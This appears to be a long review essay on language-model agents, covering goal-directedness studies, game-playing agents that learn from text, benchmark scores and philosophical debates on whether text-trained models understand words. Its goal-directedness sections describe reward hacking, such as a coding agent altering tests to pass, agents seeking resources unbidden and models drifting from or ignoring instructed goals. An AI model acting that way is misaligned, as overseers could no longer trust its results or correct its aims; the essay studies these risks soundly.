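The second assumption fails at a dinner table, where the robot can't see a fork under a napkin. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly see and to agents that act partly at random, although their randomness makes the estimate of the environment less accurate.

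To find out whether an agent's actions fit its internal model, researchers have to look inside the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes described in text. They used probes to recover a rough map of the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly matched that map. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps the model had learned from stories and games that keys are usually worth having.

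### How fully and steadily do models pursue a goal?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities, estimated by testing each ability separately. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

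They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would allow. A low score may partly reflect other training, since developers often train models to keep their answers short.

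Later models are better at sticking to an instruction, but they can still stray from it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated investment fund. Their instructions were to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly.

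The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with the original instructions and its earlier decisions still in the text. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that models work out their goals from the text at each step, which might explain the continued drift, since that text includes the old decisions. But the two groups studied different models, so this connection is only a plausible guess.

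### Is it safer to learn about people before learning to pursue goals?

The order of training arguably makes these agents easier to direct than a pure reward maximizer. A robot trained from scratch to earn a point for each plate it brings to the kitchen has no reason to leave a plate that someone is still eating from, unless the engineer thought to subtract points for taking it. A language model has learned from text that people would object. Its user can also change its goal with a sentence, whereas AlphaZero's designers would have to change the reward and train it again. This advantage isn't guaranteed. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the GPT and Gemini models switched from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions as soon as the instructions changed, but the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

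The main objection is that understanding what people want is different from being trained to do it. Once developers reward a model for results, it may learn to get the reward in ways they didn't intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests could learn to alter the tests. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because the model might have learned to exploit it. A model's knowledge of people could make reward hacking worse by helping the model predict which tricks they would overlook.

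R1-Zero is also a mild example of reward training weakening something a model had learned from text. The reward didn't depend on whether the model's reasoning was readable, and the reasoning became hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek had to add examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. This fault was easy to notice, but it would be harder to tell if a model gradually became less careful about something nobody was checking.

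Older arguments about reward maximizers also apply to any agent that pursues its goal strongly enough. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so an agent may seek them without being asked. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI to use unsafe means to reach a long-term goal. On this view, the shortfall in goal-directedness they measured offers some protection, and training models to be more persistent would remove it.

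Hägele and colleagues looked at the mistakes models make now and asked whether they resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's error can be divided into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In tests of science questions, programming and safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Larger models were often less consistent in their mistakes on hard questions, but more consistent on easy ones.

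Hägele and colleagues expect that future failures will more often look like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a hidden aim. This is some evidence against the most frightening version of the old worry. But their measure is only a share of the error, so it doesn't show how often models fail or how much damage the failures do. An agent can delete the wrong files without consistently aiming to. If models rarely develop unwanted goals by themselves, more of the remaining danger comes from goals that developers train into them by mistake. Hägele and colleagues therefore think research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

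## How much faster has progress been with text than without it?

A language model that can take actions can play the same games as an agent trained by reward, so researchers can compare how much practice each needs. The most informative experiments keep the program and the game the same and change only the text. Few such experiments exist, and one of the best predates modern language models.

### A program that read the manual

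In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) describe a program that uses the official manual to help it play Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and conquer their neighbours. David Silver later led the AlphaGo team.

The program chose its moves by Monte Carlo search. At each step of the game, it simulated 500 continuations of 20 steps each and adjusted a neural network according to the scores they reached, so the first 100 steps of a game involved a million simulated steps. For each situation, the network picked the sentence of the manual it rated most relevant and predicted which words in that sentence described the situation and which described an action. No one labeled the correct choices. If a sentence about building cities beside rivers led to higher scores, training strengthened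 the links between those words and those features of the game.

With the manual, the program beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps in 53.7% of games, compared with 26.1% for the best version without text. In full-length games, the win rates were 65.4% and 31.5%.

A control experiment suggests that reading the manual explains only part of this improvement. When the researchers shuffled all the words in the manual, the program still won 40.3% of the short games. Shuffled words contain no usable advice, so about half of the improvement probably came from the larger network that the text version needed. The other half, about 13 percentage points, is better evidence that the program benefited from the manual's content.

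The manual helped almost entirely at the start of the game. A version that lost access to it after 50 steps won 53.3% of the time, about as often as the full version. The manual is written for beginners, and Branavan and colleagues compare its effect to that of the books of opening moves that chess programs use.

### SPRING, which read a research paper

Nine years later, in *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) replaced the manual with an academic paper and the small network with GPT-4. Their agent plays Crafter, a simpler, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player has to find food and water, avoid monsters and make better and better tools. The game tracks 22 achievements.

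GPT-4 first read the source text of the paper that introduced Crafter, discarded irrelevant paragraphs and summarized the rest. Then, at every step of the game, a separate program described the screen in sentences such as "a tree is three steps to the north", and GPT-4 answered the same nine questions, including which objects were nearby, whether the last action had worked and which tasks were most urgent. Its answer to the last question was one of the game's 17 actions.

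| Player | Practice steps in Crafter | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | not counted | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 0 | 27.3% | 12.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 1 million | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Random actions | 0 | 1.6% | 2.1 |

DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own play and practises inside it. SPRING's score is nearly twice as high, but its reward is only 5% higher, which is within the margin of error. The reason is the way Crafter computes the score from the success rate *s*ᵢ, in percent, on each achievement:

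*S* = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ)) − 1

The logarithm makes rare achievements count for much more. Raising one success rate from 0% to 10% increases 1 + *S* by about 11.5%, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by only 0.5%. An agent that acts at random hardly ever makes a stone pickaxe, because that takes a long series of correct steps. The paper describes those steps, so SPRING made stone pickaxes more than ten times as often as the reinforcement learning agents.

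Without the paper, SPRING's reward fell to 0.5, which is worse than acting at random. But the paper alone was not enough. With the full paper and no list of questions, the reward was 2.4, and with the older GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 it was 3.3. The zero in the table also leaves out the work people did to write the questions and the program that described the screen, and the vast amount of text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4.

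### What the text left out

Placing a stone on the ground is one of the easiest achievements in Crafter, and agents often do it by accident, but SPRING never did. The paper doesn't describe it as useful. The text taken from the paper also omits some quantities, which an agent has to find by trial and error. According to *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of game tests for language models, these include the two pieces of wood needed for a crafting table and the eight stones needed for a furnace.

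Text can also be wrong about the world an agent is in. *Mars* (2024) describes a version of Crafter with altered rules. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the ordinary game. In one type of altered world, giving an agent written knowledge of the ordinary game made it play worse.

Combining text with practice may therefore work better than either alone. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) presents an agent that learns from reward in Crafter while a GPT model suggests goals every ten steps. After 5 million steps, the agent scored clearly higher than SPRING. In the same comparison, AdaRefiner, another agent that combines GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, scored 15.8% after 1 million steps and 28.2% after 5 million. Although it also had GPT-4's help, AdaRefiner needed between 1 and 5 million steps of play to match SPRING's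 score, which gives a rough idea of how much practice SPRING's reading replaced.

Dynalang combines the two sources in a single network. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) describes how it extends DreamerV3 so that the world model receives words along with images and learns to predict what comes next in both. If someone tells a robot that the plates are in the left-hand cupboard, a world model that uses this sentence will better predict what the camera will show when the door opens. Training on prediction alone therefore rewards connecting the words with the cupboard, and the survey *World Models* (2026) points out that nobody has to label which word goes with which object. Developers can also pretrain Dynalang on text without images or actions. It then learns to choose actions by practising on sequences that the world model generates, as DreamerV3 does.

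### Four ways to find a diamond

Minecraft has tempted researchers on both routes because finding a diamond requires a long chain of tools, from a wooden pickaxe to an iron one. Four well-known systems got there with very different training:

| System | Training before or during play | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (OpenAI, 2022) | 70,000 hours of online video, about 2,000 hours of labelled play, then reinforcement learning | Screen, mouse and keyboard | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
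| DreamerV3 (2023) | 100 million steps of its own play, or about 58 days, with no human examples | Screen and inventory, with simplified crafting and faster digging | Diamonds, though rarely |
| Voyager (2023) | No new training of GPT-4, which had already learned from text | Written descriptions in, program code out | A diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of prompting |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | About 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practice inside its own world model | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in 0.7% of one-hour games |

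Voyager seems much faster at first, since it needed no practice beyond the run itself. GPT-4 had presumably learned from players' guides to Minecraft, which explain how to make an iron pickaxe and how deep to dig. Voyager also saved each program that worked and reused it later, so it accumulated skills without any change to GPT-4.

But Voyager called ready-made functions for tasks such as walking to a place or digging up a block, and the game's software gave it the locations of objects, so it never had to aim a mouse. VPT and Dreamer 4 had to learn all of this from the picture on the screen, and making a diamond pickaxe that way takes a person about 24,000 actions. DreamerV3 had easier controls but no human examples. Because the four systems did not do the same job, the table can't show that language is faster than video or practice. It suggests that text is most valuable for deciding what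 to do next, and that Voyager needed little practice because engineers had already written the movements. SPRING had similar help from its 17 actions and its description of the screen.

### Games that come without instructions

If a language model does well only because someone has written down the rules, it should do badly in a game that nobody has explained. Partly to test this, Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that avoid language and knowledge of the outside world. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by experimenting. The games still assume what Chollet calls core knowledge, meaning very basic ideas that people share before they start playing.

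People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. An April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper listed a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages are not the share of games solved. For each level, the score is

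(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model gets 25%. If it needs 200, it gets 1%. This makes it nearly useless to try everything at random, and it exaggerates the distance between people and a model that solves a game slowly.

Scores have since risen. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. On that harness, a model has to write notes to keep information. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change that tripled the scores of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the models'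 apparent inability to learn from experience was therefore due to lost memory.

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions used, since even a model that solved a game might need to explore much more. DeepMind's AdA could also work out hidden rules quickly, but only after centuries of simulated practice on games from the same family.

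Astra's notes resemble an explicit world model. They list where objects were, what each control did and which moves Astra planned to make. In a separate test where it could run its own code, Astra wrote programs to find routes through a maze and predict where the patrols would go, then checked those predictions against what happened.

These scores don't show that general learning ability grew out of text, because Astra had also learned from images and the scores compare general models with people, not with similar models that never processed text. Practice on similar games may also have contributed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles is a plausible reason for its gains. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus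 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

The results rule out the strong claim that systems which began with text can use only rules that somebody has explained to them. They are weaker evidence about kitchen work, where the same grip on a wet plate can hold one time and slip the next. The games are closed and deterministic, as ARC Prize itself points out, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

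### A gap of 100,000 years

The difference in available data explains much of why the two routes moved at different speeds. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Ambi Robotics, calls it a 100,000-year gap in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). Van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that a person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train large language models.

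A calculation with round numbers, not necessarily Goldberg's own, gives a similar result:

- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 47 billion minutes
- 47 billion minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes per year ≈ 89,000 years

This assumes that the person never sleeps. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 268,000 years.

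IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data in less than a year. That is about 11 years of continuous recording, so Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is almost 9,000 times as large. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would take ten years to produce that much data.

The calculation's weak point is that it treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of moving, for no particular reason. An hour of robot data contains camera images, joint positions and perhaps forces, which take up far more storage than an hour's reading. But much of this data is repetitive, since a robot that wipes the same table all afternoon produces hours of data with little variety. A robot may also need far less than 100,000 years to become useful, as QT-Opt's arms learned to grasp reliably in four months.

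The quantity of experience also can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of tens of thousands of years, which is close to Goldberg's figure, but it learned only Dota 2. Fifteen trillion tokens of text cover cooking, law, chemistry, gossip and instruction manuals. A simulator can produce as many years of experience as anyone is willing to pay for, but only of the things its designers put in.

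### Is this a fair race?

People wrote that text for their own reasons, and AI developers got it almost free. The writers drew on experience they already had. Someone had to play Civilization II before writing its manual, and Crafter's designer wrote the paper about it. The zero steps of practice in SPRING's table entry count only SPRING's own experience, not the writers'.

This hardly matters to an engineer who wants a working agent next month, because the text exists, but it is important for whether text can replace experience. In these cases, the text passed on experience that somebody else had already had. If nobody has had the experience or written it down, as with a robot that has a newly designed gripper, there is nothing to pass on.

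The language route also had more money and computing power behind it. Silver and Sutton say that researchers "largely discarded" learning from experience in favour of more general systems trained on human data. Some of the difference in speed may therefore be due to greater effort. But faster progress also attracted investment. OpenAI, for example, left robotics partly because its work in data-rich fields was going faster. Since that investment then produced more progress, it is very hard to say how well the older route would have done with the same budget.

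Recent progress is also difficult to credit to either pretraining on text or reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained most of its final mathematics score through reinforcement learning, but that would hardly have worked without pretraining.

A fair comparison would give two agents the same computing power, controls and hours of practice, and train only one of them on text. The Civilization experiment comes close, because it compared agents given the manual with agents given a shuffled version of it. The manual gave a real but moderate benefit, mostly in the opening of the game. The differences in Crafter and Minecraft are much larger, but the agents compared there differed in more than text.

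### Does human text have a ceiling?

Text might limit how far an agent can eventually go, even if it gives the agent an enormous head start. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. New theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition not in existing text. Silver and Sutton also expect developers to run out of high-quality writing that could still improve a strong model.

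Silver and Sutton see a similar limit when people judge an agent's answers. Suppose an expert rates plans for clearing a table without watching anyone carry them out. If a robot proposes an odd-looking stack that is the safest, the expert may give it a low mark, and the robot will learn to stop suggesting it. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from results, such as the number of broken plates, and call these *grounded rewards*. A person can still supply one, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good.

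The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games is also evidence that a program can learn mainly from data it generates itself.

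One reply is that this argument applies to a method that leading developers no longer use by itself. Silver and Sutton argue against imitation "in isolation", but models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn first from text and then from rewards. In 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, a model that started from human text was still able to go beyond it. This is compatible with what Silver and Sutton wrote, but it suggests that the ceiling comes from training on text alone, which is a reason to add another stage of training.

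The proposal for grounded rewards has a harder problem. Proof checkers and chess programs give definite answers in closed worlds, but Silver and Sutton admit that earlier game-playing agents did not progress from such problems to open-ended reality. They suggest that a neural network could combine real signals, such as heart rate and hours of sleep, into a reward that fits the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could correct it over time. This might work, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine the signals, and the agent would have new ways to hack the reward.

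Sans, in *Entry #3*, is much less polite and accuses the two of dismissing profound challenges and encouraging people to think of machines as if they were human. The first accusation has some merit, because their plan depends so heavily on the reward. Silver has acted on his view by leaving DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), the company's first funding round was reported at around $1 billion, so he has a financial as well as an intellectual interest in the argument.

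Silver and Sutton's argument most relevant to physical experience is a thought experiment about models trained on old writing. A model trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits living in things, and one trained a thousand years ago might have appealed to God. Silver and Sutton say that people got past these explanations by making hypotheses and running experiments, and that a model without such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A defender of text can answer that modern writing includes the experiments, the methods and the mistakes, so a model trained on it has a far better start than one trained on myths. Such a model might even propose the right experiment, but somebody would still have to carry it out and tell the model what happened.

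## Does understanding words about the world require senses or a body?

If a text-only model proposes a sensible experiment to find out when wet glasses slip, does it mean anything by the word "glass"? *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

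### Harnad's dictionary

The best-known version of the problem is older than today's language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one word leads to other words, and looking those up leads to more. Harnad thought a codebreaker might manage this by relying on a first language and on experience of the world. For someone with no first language he thought it was impossible, and he considered this close to the position of a computer that only manipulates symbols. His argument goes roughly like this:

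1. A symbol system combines symbols under explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses or glasses, but the rules work the same way whether or not anyone does.
3. The meaning therefore comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book.
4. Definitions connect symbols only to more symbols.
5. For its symbols to have a meaning of their own, the system must connect at least some of them to the world by other means.

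Harnad thought a word could inherit its grounding from other words, so not every word needed its own connection to the senses. Suppose a system has learned to recognize horses through its senses, by finding the features that distinguish them from donkeys and mules, and has learned to recognize stripes in the same way. Someone could then teach it "zebra" with the description "a horse with stripes", and it could recognize the first zebra it came across.

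This argument may not apply to language models. Harnad aimed it at programs with explicit rules, and he didn't count neural networks as symbol systems. He expected neural networks to solve the problem by learning which features of the sensory input go with which name. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that his argument covers only symbolic AI, and they raise the question again for vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model computes with. The first step of Harnad's argument is false of such a model, but the comparison with the dictionary still has some force, because a text-only model learns all its vectors from text, while the networks Harnad had in mind received sensory input along with the names.

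### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their argument directly at language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a set of pairs:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of *communicative intents*, the purposes for which people use expressions. If a dinner guest says "It's dark in here", the intent might be to get someone to light the candle. Understanding, on this definition, means getting from the expression *e* to the intent *i*. The argument is then short:

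1. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn the connection.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it processes.

They illustrate the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never observed anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

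Small talk goes well because a reply only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends a compliment B often used, which A may well accept. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller gave the same problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

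The bear example is a less decisive test than it seems, because the octopus learns only from two people's chat, whereas a large collection of writing includes plenty of advice about bears. A text-only model could adapt that advice to a person holding two sticks. Its success would not prove that it understood the word "stick", but it would be evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form must fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

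They reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But memorizing isn't the only alternative to understanding. A predictor can also handle new cases by learning the structure behind old ones, as Othello-GPT did with an opening missing from its training data.

A second example shows that Bender and Koller's argument depends on what counts as form. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asked to run one. They think this is impossible, since the code doesn't include what the programs do. But they admit that much of this code comes with unit tests, which list inputs alongside the correct outputs. A learner built to recognize these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary writing contains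 rough equivalents, such as a recipe followed by readers' complaints that the cake collapsed. Unit tests and complaints are both text, so it is hard to see why only the tests should provide grounding.

### Is meaning a matter of how concepts relate?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning has to connect a word to something outside language. Their example is a postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. People who know the word can judge these possibilities, even though nobody has considered them all in advance. They conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this the *conceptual role* view. It also easily accounts for words like "justice", which have no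 obvious object to point at.

On this view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew water's chemical composition. The word still had meaning for them. Reference is one optional part of a word's role, and it matters more for some words than for others.

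This also changes what would count as evidence. Bender and Koller argue from the training data, while Piantadosi and Hill say that nobody can tell which meanings a model has from its data, design or training task. They say researchers have to examine how the model's internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill expect at least some of the right relations to be there because human concepts produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

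The comparison with gravity shows a weakness in their case, since the network that Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them well without learning Newton's law. Text may contain enough information to recover people's concepts, but a model could predict the text well without recovering them.

Philosophers have objections too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to what follows from what. A model that connects "stamp" with "letter" but draws the wrong conclusions from a sentence about stamps would meet only some of the theory's requirements. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the approach fails even for logical words such as "and", which should be its easiest cases because "and" doesn't refer to an object and students learn its role from a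 few rules.

### Can a model inherit reference from the people who wrote the text?

Another reply is that words must be linked to things, but a speaker need not make that link personally. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete": ants happen to trace it in the sand, or a student called Luke texts it after reading it in a short article, his only source of information about Peano.

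The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano. Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Philosophers who hold that reference depends on such facts outside the speaker's mind are called *externalists*.

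People can use many ordinary words to refer to things they can't recognize. Plenty of people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and say "beech", they have misidentified the tree. Their word still refers to beeches, partly because they rely on people who know the difference.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the claim that a language model receives only form. Its text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and those words have a history whether or not the model has access to it. So the lack of sensory contact doesn't by itself prevent a model's word "Peano" from referring to Peano. Reference depends instead on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the way Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does.

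A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam exposes a gap in the conceptual role view. He imagines a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water" and reason about it exactly as people on Earth reason about water. The relations among their concepts are the same, but their word refers to a different substance. If so, relations among concepts can't fully determine what a word refers to.

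Intention is the difficult part for externalists. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, as requiring that a person who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke doesn't need an intention based on true beliefs about Peano, since he has hardly any such beliefs. But he presumably does intend to use the name as others do, and it is disputed whether a language model can intend even that.

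This reply is also limited to whether the model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A person can refer to beeches without being able to find one in a forest, so inherited reference would not help a robot pick out the wine glass.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers considers whether a mind needs senses at all. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the argument he opposes as two premises and a conclusion:

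1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Language models therefore lack genuine thought.

Chalmers attacks the second premise by describing a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. It might begin with arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He finds nothing incoherent in this, and argues that such a being is possible unless someone can show that thinking depends on sensing in some hidden way.

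He looks for that dependence in several theories and finds that the evidence supports only weak versions of them. For example, the concept of red may well consist partly of sensory experience, but the concept of two probably doesn't. Some thinking may involve the body, but it doesn't follow that all thinking must.

A language model at least receives text, so Chalmers also imagines a pure thinker that can use language. It could come to think about Barack Obama by processing sentences about him, much as people do when they learn about someone from a newspaper. It would still lack a full grasp of "red", of bodily actions such as dancing, and perhaps of space.

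Chalmers does not claim that language models think, and he sets aside other possible reasons why they can't, such as a lack of consciousness. His argument also relies on what people can coherently imagine, which is a weak guide if thinking turns out to have an essence that nobody has discovered. Still, his opponents need to explain why thinking about arithmetic, and not just about colour, should depend on having senses.

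### The case for starting with the body

Defenders of embodiment make claims about both meaning and competence. Spiegel (2025), in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, begins with competence. People can play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. Spiegel argues that many physical problems can't be fully turned into symbols, so an AGI that can solve them needs some model of the physical world beyond what people can say about it. Success at Othello is therefore weak evidence about whether text could teach a system to wash dishes.

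Spiegel illustrates his claim about meaning with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple", which is grammatical but absurd. People notice the absurdity because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system without that knowledge could instead learn a special grammar rule that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of things. Spiegel suspects that language models do something like this, and he denies that it amounts to understanding what the words mean.

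The example supports Spiegel's view less than he suggests. A model with a separate rule for each ordered pair of 10,000 objects would need about 100 million rules. Storing a rough size for each object would take only 10,000 numbers and would settle most comparisons. Spiegel says that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, which here might be the sizes. He could still object that a number learned from text isn't an understanding of size, but the disagreement would then be about meaning again, rather than about whether the model has only rules of grammar.

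Spiegel also doubts that adding pictures will help much. Developers often build separate parts for text, images and actions and then join them, which he thinks is unlikely to produce coherent concepts. He would make interaction with the environment primary, as Brooks did, and use one system for all perception and another for all action. He predicts that joining separate parts will not produce human-level physical reasoning in the near term. Researchers can test this prediction with robots because it concerns what the systems can do.

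In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of brains to argue that AI developers have reversed the natural order. Animals first learn to predict and control their surroundings, and humans build language on that learning, but developers often start with a language model and add vision and movement to it. For example, a child handles things that break before learning the word "fragile", whereas a robot built on a language model starts with the word and must then connect it to a careful grip.

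They describe five kinds of brain system that support this earlier learning:

- A map-like system tracks where the animal is, and people seem to reuse it for abstract tasks such as comparing how competent and popular fictional characters are.
- Other circuits detect *affordances*, the actions an object makes possible for a particular body. A branch may be climbable for a monkey but not for a cow.
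- Systems for curiosity estimate where the animal is likely to learn something new.
- Systems that monitor the body predict hunger, cold and other needs, so animals have goals from the start.
- When an animal moves, its brain predicts the sensations that the movement will cause, which helps it distinguish its own effects from outside events.

Most of this evidence concerns competence, such as finding a route or reaching for a fruit, rather than the claim that words get their meaning from models built in this way. The brain evidence supports that claim as an account of how humans learn words, but it doesn't show that every system has to learn them in the same order.

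Some of the evidence complicates the emphasis on experience. Parts of the brain's map are active before an animal has explored anywhere, so some of the map's structure evidently comes from evolution. Action then adjusts it to fit the world. A defender of text could argue that pretraining might likewise give a robot some structure in advance, though Pezzulo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They accept that nobody yet knows which biological features are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of evolution.

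### Two test cases

The positions are easier to compare when applied to the same two cases: a person who has never seen colour but otherwise lives a normal life, and a text-only model that later gets a camera.

| Position | Does the person understand "red"? | What does the camera change? |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Partly, through descriptions in words she has already grounded, but she can't pick out red things by sight | Nothing by itself; the model must learn to pick out and name things in the pictures |
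| Bender and Koller | Largely, because she can learn what people intend by it | The model can learn some meaning if its training connects pictures with what people say about them |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes, apart from how red looks | Words that already had some meaning gain more |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Her word refers to red, as other people's "elm" refers to elms | Nothing essential, since reference depends on the word's history |
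| Chalmers | Partly; seeing red would complete the concept | The model might gain sensory concepts, but not necessarily better answers |
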